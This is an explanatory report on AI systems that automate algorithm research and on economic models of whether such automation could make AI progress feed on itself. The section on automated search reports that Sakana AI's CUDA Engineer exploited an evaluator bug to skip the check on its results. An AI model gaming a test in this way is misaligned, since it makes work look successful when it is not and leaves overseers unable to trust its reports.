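Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A program can try and discard ideas with much less effort than a person can. Since 2025, several groups have used AI systems to search for better algorithms, including ones for training AI. These systems have made some real discoveries, but in published work on language models they have mostly tuned settings and combined known techniques.

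### How an automated search works

Most of these systems repeat the same loop. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs the first and scores it, for example by the time it takes to train a model to a given loss. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a few of the best versions found so far.
2. Show them to a language model, with their scores, and ask for a change to the code.
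3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Store the new version and start again.

The loop works best when scoring is quick. One machine can test 288 changes a day with five-minute training runs, but only about six a year with runs as long as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. A search for improvements to large models therefore usually has to use small ones, and the gains may not carry over.

Testing many changes also produces false discoveries. If 700 changes have no effect and scores vary at random between runs, the best will still look about three standard deviations better than the original. Repeating the most successful runs exposes most of these flukes, but it doesn't help if the system has found a flaw in the evaluator. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some programs for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. The company soon acknowledged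 that the system had exploited a bug to avoid the check on its results.

### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs this loop with two versions of the company's Gemini model, a fast one that makes many proposals and a stronger one that makes fewer. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had improved several parts of Google's computing, including the training of Gemini.

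A chip multiplies the large matrices used in training by cutting them into blocks that fit its fast memory. The best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of the shapes that came up in real use, and the team tested the result on the other half. The new rule made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

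These results are closer to tuning than invention. Engineers already knew that block sizes mattered, and AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken them months. A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends billions on chips, but it would take about 70 such savings to halve training time.

One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results was closer to a new idea. The best general method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices had come from Volker Strassen's 1969 work and needed 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the numbers are complex. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. A program could score solutions to these problems, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the system would do in mathematics generally.

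### A machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Another DeepMind team came closer to automating the invention of a training method. People wrote the formulas that algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO use to turn rewards into changes to an agent's network. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., Nature, 2025) replaced those formulas with a second neural network, which takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards and outputs targets for the agent to learn from.

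Many agents learned to play games under the current rule. The researchers then calculated how small changes to the rule's parameters would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the parameters to increase those rewards. This method applies gradient descent to the rule itself, so no language model had to propose code changes.

The team developed one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Its typical score on them was 13.9 times the human benchmark, higher than any existing rule's, including that of DeepMind's MuZero. It also beat the published rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its development. The search for the rule used about as much game play as three ordinary experiments on the Atari games.

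One new part of Disco57 is how it uses some of the agents' predictions. Nobody had specified what these predictions meant, and the rule learned to use them to anticipate large rewards and changes in the agent's behavior. But people chose the networks' structure and the information available to the rule, and Junhyuk Oh, who led the work, had published an earlier version of the approach in 2020. The experiments covered only games and similar simulated environments, so they don't show that the rule would improve language model training.

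### Searches for better language model training

In 2025, AI systems had trouble even repeating human discoveries. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turned the NanoGPT contest into 19 tasks. In each task, a system using a model such as o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the program behind one record and tried to match the speedup of the next. Without hints, no system recovered more than 20% of the human speedup. With detailed descriptions of what the next contestant had changed, the best recovered a little under half. Much of the difficulty was therefore in making a known idea work.

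Newer models did better in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where models proposed ideas and an automated system wrote and ran the experiments. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. That is a large gain over a simple starting program, but people in the public contest had already reached about two minutes. The models often suggested changes to the algorithm as well as to its settings, though their progress usually leveled off early.

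The same search raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4% by changing its reinforcement learning method. This gain is harder to interpret because scores in that model family can rise sharply even when the training rewards are random.

A more convincing test started from a program that an expert had already tuned. In March 2026 Karpathy left an AI agent to improve his nanochat program for about two days. The agent tried roughly 700 changes on a small model and found about 20 that helped. All of them also helped a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The agent mostly tuned settings and corrected oversights. For example, Karpathy had left out a multiplier that keeps attention focused and forgotten to regularize one set of parameters.

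None of these changes was a new concept, but they are good evidence that small gains remained unexploited. Without the author's help, an agent found an 11% saving in a program he knew thoroughly. About 97% of the agent's attempts failed, which would have discouraged a person more than it slowed the agent.

Companies' internal tests show much larger gains, but from starting points that are easier to improve. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But the task is to run a given training procedure faster, so a high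 score is evidence of engineering skill rather than of a better learning method.

Anthropic also checked several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. According to the model's system card, each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

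### Algorithms that theorists had missed for decades

The clearest new ideas have come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI systems in October and November 2026 solved problems that experts had worked on for decades.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A simple method sorts the numbers and then scans the list once for each of them, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method, from 1962, takes about n³ steps. Researchers had found methods that were faster by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, but many believed that nobody could lower either exponent. They used these two assumptions to argue that dozens of other problems were also hard.

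*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), refuted the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially n^2 steps and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) essentially n^3. Its algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

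The savings are far too small to be useful in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n², which makes it faster by a factor of n^0.0008. The shortest-paths method is faster by a factor of n^0.0005.

| Size of the problem, n | Gain for 3SUM | Gain for shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| One million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| One billion | 1.7% | 1.0% |
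| 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 16% | 10% |

The 3SUM method would need a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to run twice as fast. Constant factors also matter, because even 2% more work per step would cancel the whole gain at a billion numbers.

A tiny reduction in the exponent is still a discovery, because no amount of tuning the old methods would have produced it. The exponents may fall further now that researchers know they can be lowered. Strassen lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it to about 2.37. The methods with the lowest exponents are too cumbersome for real computers.

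On November 24, OpenAI released a solution to another old problem, this one in linear programming, which finds the best values for many quantities subject to linear limits. Airlines use it to plan schedules. The simplex method of 1947 works well in practice, but every known version with a worst-case analysis could take a very long time on specially constructed problems. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a method with a good worst-case guarantee, but its number of arithmetic steps depends on how many digits the numbers have. The problem was to find a method without that dependence, called a strongly polynomial method, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts calls it one of the field's two big open problems. Number length rarely limits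 existing solvers, so a better guarantee does not by itself make them faster.

These results weaken the argument that a valuable idea would already be known if it existed, since many experts had looked for these algorithms. They are less informative about AI training, because a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing a training idea may require a large experiment. Looking only at the successes also leaves out the open problems that the same models tried and failed to solve.

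### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies keep many of their training methods secret, so published discoveries are an incomplete record of what automated researchers have found. Faster improvement in a company's models would be indirect evidence that AI is speeding up the search for better methods. METR looked for such evidence between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees.

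METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

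The shape of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with the arrival of Mythos could fit if only the public models are counted, but that the unreleased models make this unlikely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

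METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

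Employees' accounts suggest that AI could help by letting researchers test more ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they try many more with AI. Such experiments should uncover small improvements like those Karpathy's agent found. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

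### Research compute and late reasoning training as other explanations

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more of this compute, because their new ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. Using a simple model of how labor and compute combine, Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and 20% to everything else. By that split, if METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is right, AI's direct contribution would have raised the pace by only about 40%.

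Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, so the split of credit between compute and AI depends on assumptions about cost. If extra chips became much more expensive as Anthropic bought more, it would have bought fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But research compute explains an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before.

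The two estimates also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI was indirectly responsible for that compute's contribution too, and METR's 80% could still be right. But Tadepalli's lower share is more relevant to how fast AI could use up an algorithmic overhang without more chips.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was simply late to gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and looks similar. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time by then, since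 it also had capable coding agents.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI accounted for most of the faster pace a year later, but most of the evidence for that judgment is secret. Anthropic's models had also progressed unusually slowly before the change, which could make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

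OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that this may reflect human research rather than the work of automated researchers, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around that time as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, part of the sudden gain came from improvements that OpenAI already knew about but had not yet used in a large model.

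### Research tasks that are hard to score

Automated searches depend on a score, and much research has none. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, METR tested public models on work with and without scores. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning they succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

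Automated researchers did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

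Company records suggest that ordinary research work is also harder than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons predicted from benchmarks with data on internal model use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are often badly specified, so a model may spend hours on the wrong problem even if it writes excellent code.

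METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

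## How fast automated researchers could use up the stock

If automated researchers could find most kinds of improvement, they would begin with the ideas that people had left unexploited. Progress would come in a burst, then slow as those ideas ran out. It would keep accelerating only if each round of discoveries sped up the next.

The earlier model of the stock gives a rough picture of the burst. In that model, b ideas become feasible each year, and researchers find each waiting idea at a rate of h per year. Suppose that automation raises this rate to h′ and leaves b unchanged. The number of waiting ideas then moves from b/h towards b/h′:

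S(t) = b/h′ + (b/h − b/h′)e^(−h′t)

With b = 5 and h = 0.25, the stock starts at twenty ideas. If automated researchers search ten times as fast, h′ is 2.5 and the stock falls towards two. The time constant is 1/h′, or about five months, and 63% of the fall happens in that time.

| Time after automation | Ideas waiting | Discoveries per year at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 50 |
| 6 months | 7.2 | 18 |
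| 1 year | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 2 years | 2.1 | 5.3 |

The automated researchers would find about 22 ideas in the first year, more than people would have found in four years, but only about six in the second. After that, discoveries would return to five a year, the rate before automation, because progress would depend on how fast new ideas become feasible. The size of the burst depends on the average delay, before automation, between an idea becoming feasible and being discovered. If that delay had been one year instead of four, the whole burst would add less than a year of ordinary progress.

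Current AI agents seem able to use up only part of a stock of ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun in which agents found speedups cheaply at first, but the returns then fell much faster than the returns to human labor. Progress more or less stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples when you can reach only to a certain height. A better model reaches higher, so each new generation might bring its own burst of speedups.

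### When progress would feed on itself

Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, who can then find further improvements. Against this, the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists usually describe the balance with the equation

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

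Dividing by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to R^λ A^(−β). That rate stays constant if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. During steady progress, therefore,

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of R)

This ratio is the returns to research effort, and both growth rates can be estimated from past data. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, R grows in proportion to A if nothing else limits it. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so as A rises, the growth rate increases if r is above 1 and decreases if r is below 1.

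Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One automated researcher produces one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. In the slowing run below, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (r = 0.63). In the accelerating run, it takes 1.5 times as many (r = 1.71).

| Doubling | Researchers | Slowing run: papers needed | Months | Accelerating run: papers needed | Months |
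|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months. In the accelerating run, the times shrink by a quarter at each step, so their total approaches eight months as the doublings continue. Taken literally, this pattern would make efficiency infinite after eight months, but r must fall to zero as software nears its physical limits.

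Progress can be rapid even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give a 32-fold gain in ten months, even though each takes longer than the last.

An r above 1 does not guarantee runaway growth either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model now takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could cut the next run to a third of the length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

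### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI produced the most detailed historical estimates, measuring research effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table also includes later estimates for AI as a whole.

| Subject | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – |
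| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 |
| The same, with a fixed supply of chips | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| Language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | about 1 | – |
| Efficiency of AI, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson got their range of 1 to 4 for r by adjusting the historical figures upwards. They added up to a factor of two for improvements in later training stages and in the speed of running models, which multiply the gains from basic training, and about another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency statistics don't measure. Both adjustments are guesses, and without them r would be much closer to 1.

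*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simpler calculation. If algorithms improve threefold a year and research inputs also triple, r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. This result is fragile because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. With the same growth in inputs, a tenfold yearly improvement gives r = 2.1, and a 1.5-fold improvement, which is one estimate for small training runs, gives r = 0.37.

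Using a single r also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption by separating efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. The returns to efficiency and to capability must therefore both exceed 1.

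Tadepalli estimated the returns to capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) by combining METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people. Capability therefore seems to be improving fast enough for progress to sustain itself, while efficiency is close to the threshold. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. That share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

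*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also proposes a test that companies could run on their own data. With r near 1 and the usual relation between compute and capability, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between the two releases Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be rising, and the comparison leaves out the stronger models released since.

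### The limit set by experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli analyzed Anthropic's acceleration with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute here means the compute available for research, mainly experiments. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold increase in labor would be as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking and meetings as well as coding. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would duplicate some of one another's work.

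With research compute fixed, software progress is 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labor and 12.6 times as fast with a hundred times. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labor, which matches a guess METR (2026) published in July. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would therefore be hard to achieve through labor alone.

Total AI progress would speed up less than software progress. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. If compute stopped growing, software progress would have to be twice as fast to keep total progress at its old pace. A tenfold increase in labor would then make total progress only about 1.8 times as fast as before.

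Automated researchers also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for the same supply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI supplied all the labor and Greenblatt's formula held, the best split would be 55% of the chips for automated researchers and 45% for experiments.

The formula also implies a higher threshold for self-sustaining progress. If labor grows in proportion to A but compute does not, research effort grows only as A^0.55. An r that counts all research inputs must then exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. The 49% in Tadepalli's simulations does not reflect this higher threshold, because that model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The same adjustment would lower the productivity gain per index point in the Anthropic example from 9% to about 5%.

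Better algorithms might also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of A halved the compute needed for every experiment, the effective supply of experiments would grow along with labor and the threshold would return to 1. Eth and Davidson give the example of an algorithm that lets anyone with a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3. But a company trying to improve its best model may need experiments close to that model's size. When it uses better algorithms to train a more powerful model on the same chips, it can't run more of those experiments than before.

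### Can labor replace compute?

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, since more labor always helps. A more general formula allows for one:

pace = (0.55L^ρ + 0.45K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is labor and K is research compute, both measured relative to their present levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Greenblatt's formula is the case σ = 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research, because even unlimited labor cannot make up for the experiments that there isn't enough compute to run.

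Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates such a ceiling with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). The table shows how much the result depends on ρ when the weights stay at 0.55 and 0.45 and compute is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1 times as fast | 41 times | No ceiling |
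| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows correspond roughly to two estimates from the same data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labor, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If falling prices explain the shift, σ is 2.58, and compute and labor substitute easily for each other.

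But companies may have bought more compute because bigger models need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could afford. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This version gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra labor would be almost useless without more experiments.

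The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about self-sustaining progress. Such progress is possible with σ above 1 if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1 and fixed compute, it can happen only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

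The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate by Josh You at Epoch AI put experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs at 10%. It would be harmless if the assumed ratio of a third were wrong by a constant factor, but if the true ratio changed over time, it would distort the results, especially in the second version.

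In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, not on labor, partly because this keeps the model simple. If they are right, millions of automated researchers on a fixed set of chips would not speed up algorithmic progress.

The ceilings in the table also depend on starting from today's mix of labor and compute. If the same formula with σ = 0.5 were applied to a company with the same chips but a single slow employee, it would imply that adding researchers could never raise the company's progress much more than twofold. Real companies with thousands of employees surely progress more than twice as fast as that company would. So either the elasticity is higher than 0.5, or the weight on labor is much larger when labor is scarce.

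Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to make progress on the question. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare what they achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

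### Scale-dependent improvements and fixed compute

The estimates of r may also be too high for a world with fixed compute. They rely on measured algorithmic progress, and much of that progress came from improvements whose gains grew as training runs got bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two figures based on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, and nearly all of it came from the Transformer.

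Growth rates depend on logarithms, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Efficiency doubled every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. Using the second rate would cut an estimate of r roughly in half, enough to move most central estimates below 1. The true effect could be larger, because the study treated the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one estimate that puts this gain at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at twentyfold at 10²⁰, both growing with compute.

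*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows what is at stake with two formulas for capability, C, where T is training compute:

C = A × T, or C = min(A, T) × T

In the first case, better algorithms always help. In the second, they help only until A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until the developer buys more compute, even if automated researchers keep inventing better methods.

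The same paper gives a reason the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up, and nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed compute budget. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could search for those methods instead, a response economists call directed technical change. University groups already do some of this because they can't afford large runs. The NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps the hardware fixed, suggests that such a search can find many improvements, at least for small models.

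Davidson replied to the objection in November 2026. He agrees that scale dependence inflates r, but argues that the error is small if companies compare each new model with a recent one instead of with an old method like the LSTM.

In Davidson's invented example of a yearly comparison, holding compute constant lowers the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, this correction lowers r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9, which would matter near the threshold. But Davidson thinks companies probably make such comparisons every few months. If discoveries arrive evenly through the year, quarterly comparisons would overstate the yearly gain by about 7% instead of 33%, and an r of 1.2 would fall only to about 1.1.

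This is a good defense of companies' internal figures, if they do measure progress that way. It is a weaker defense of the published estimates, because the threefold rate behind the r of 1 comes from a statistical study of models from 2012 to 2023. Davidson wants companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale.

A second effect of growing compute would remain even with perfect measurement. Eth and Davidson note that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale, as bigger machines made new kinds of experiments possible. With fixed hardware, those easy ideas would run out. In the draining model, both b and S would fall, and there could eventually be fewer discoveries per year than before automation.

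Forethought's *Notes* adds that rapid progress could also be more likely if each scale has its own pool of ideas, because the pools at future scales may be much richer than those at past ones. Automated researchers that arrived when companies could train with 10³² FLOP might find many methods that nobody could use at 10²⁷. The timing of automation would then matter as much as the average value of r.

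### Which ideas labor alone could find

How fast automated researchers could use up the stock depends on why its ideas are still unexploited. If people neglected ideas they had enough compute to test, automated researchers could find them with little extra compute. If the experiments need more compute than is available, adding researchers will mostly increase the number of experiments waiting for chips.

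Suppose half of the 20 waiting ideas are neglected and half need large experiments, and automation speeds up the search tenfold only for the neglected half. The stock then falls towards 11 instead of 2, and 10 of those 11 ideas need large experiments. The first year yields about 13 discoveries instead of about 22.

A company with 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments could run 100,000 tests of 10²¹ FLOP each, but only 100 tests of 10²⁴ FLOP. Half of the innovations in Barnett's study fell below the smaller size. If 3% of tests succeeded, as with Karpathy's agent, the company would get 3,000 successes from the smaller tests or three from the larger ones. With the smaller tests, it would probably run out of good ideas long before it ran out of compute.

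In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) looks at how much ideas that need little compute contribute. His team got a 3.5-fold gain by adding layer normalization, a newer encoding of word positions and FlashAttention to a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. He estimates that compute-dependent advances, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, gave gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more at large scale and account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. If he is right, automated researchers without more compute could find many ideas and still miss most of the possible gains.

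However, an improvement that grows with scale can still be visible in a small experiment. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was, so researchers could have found it without more compute. Researchers can also train models of several sizes and check whether a new method's advantage grows, which can reveal gains that a single small run would miss. Porian and colleagues did something similar for the balance between model size and data, using a tiny fraction of DeepMind's compute.

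Part of the disagreement is how far this approach can go. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could do much of their work with such predictions. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Josephson answers that an experiment considered small at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. Better judgment can reduce the compute needed to find a compute-gated idea, but probably can't eliminate it.

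Automated researchers could supply some missing prerequisites, such as software tools, datasets and reinforcement learning problems, with little more than their own labor. But reinforcement learning for reasoning first needed a stronger base model, and producing one usually takes a large training run.

The neglected ideas may also be concentrated in one part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a training process with two necessary steps. If each takes half the compute and AI can improve only one, total efficiency can at most double, even if that step ends up needing no compute at all. Automated researchers are best at tasks with a quick, reliable score, so they might use up the ideas for faster code within months and make little difference to the choice of architecture or training data.
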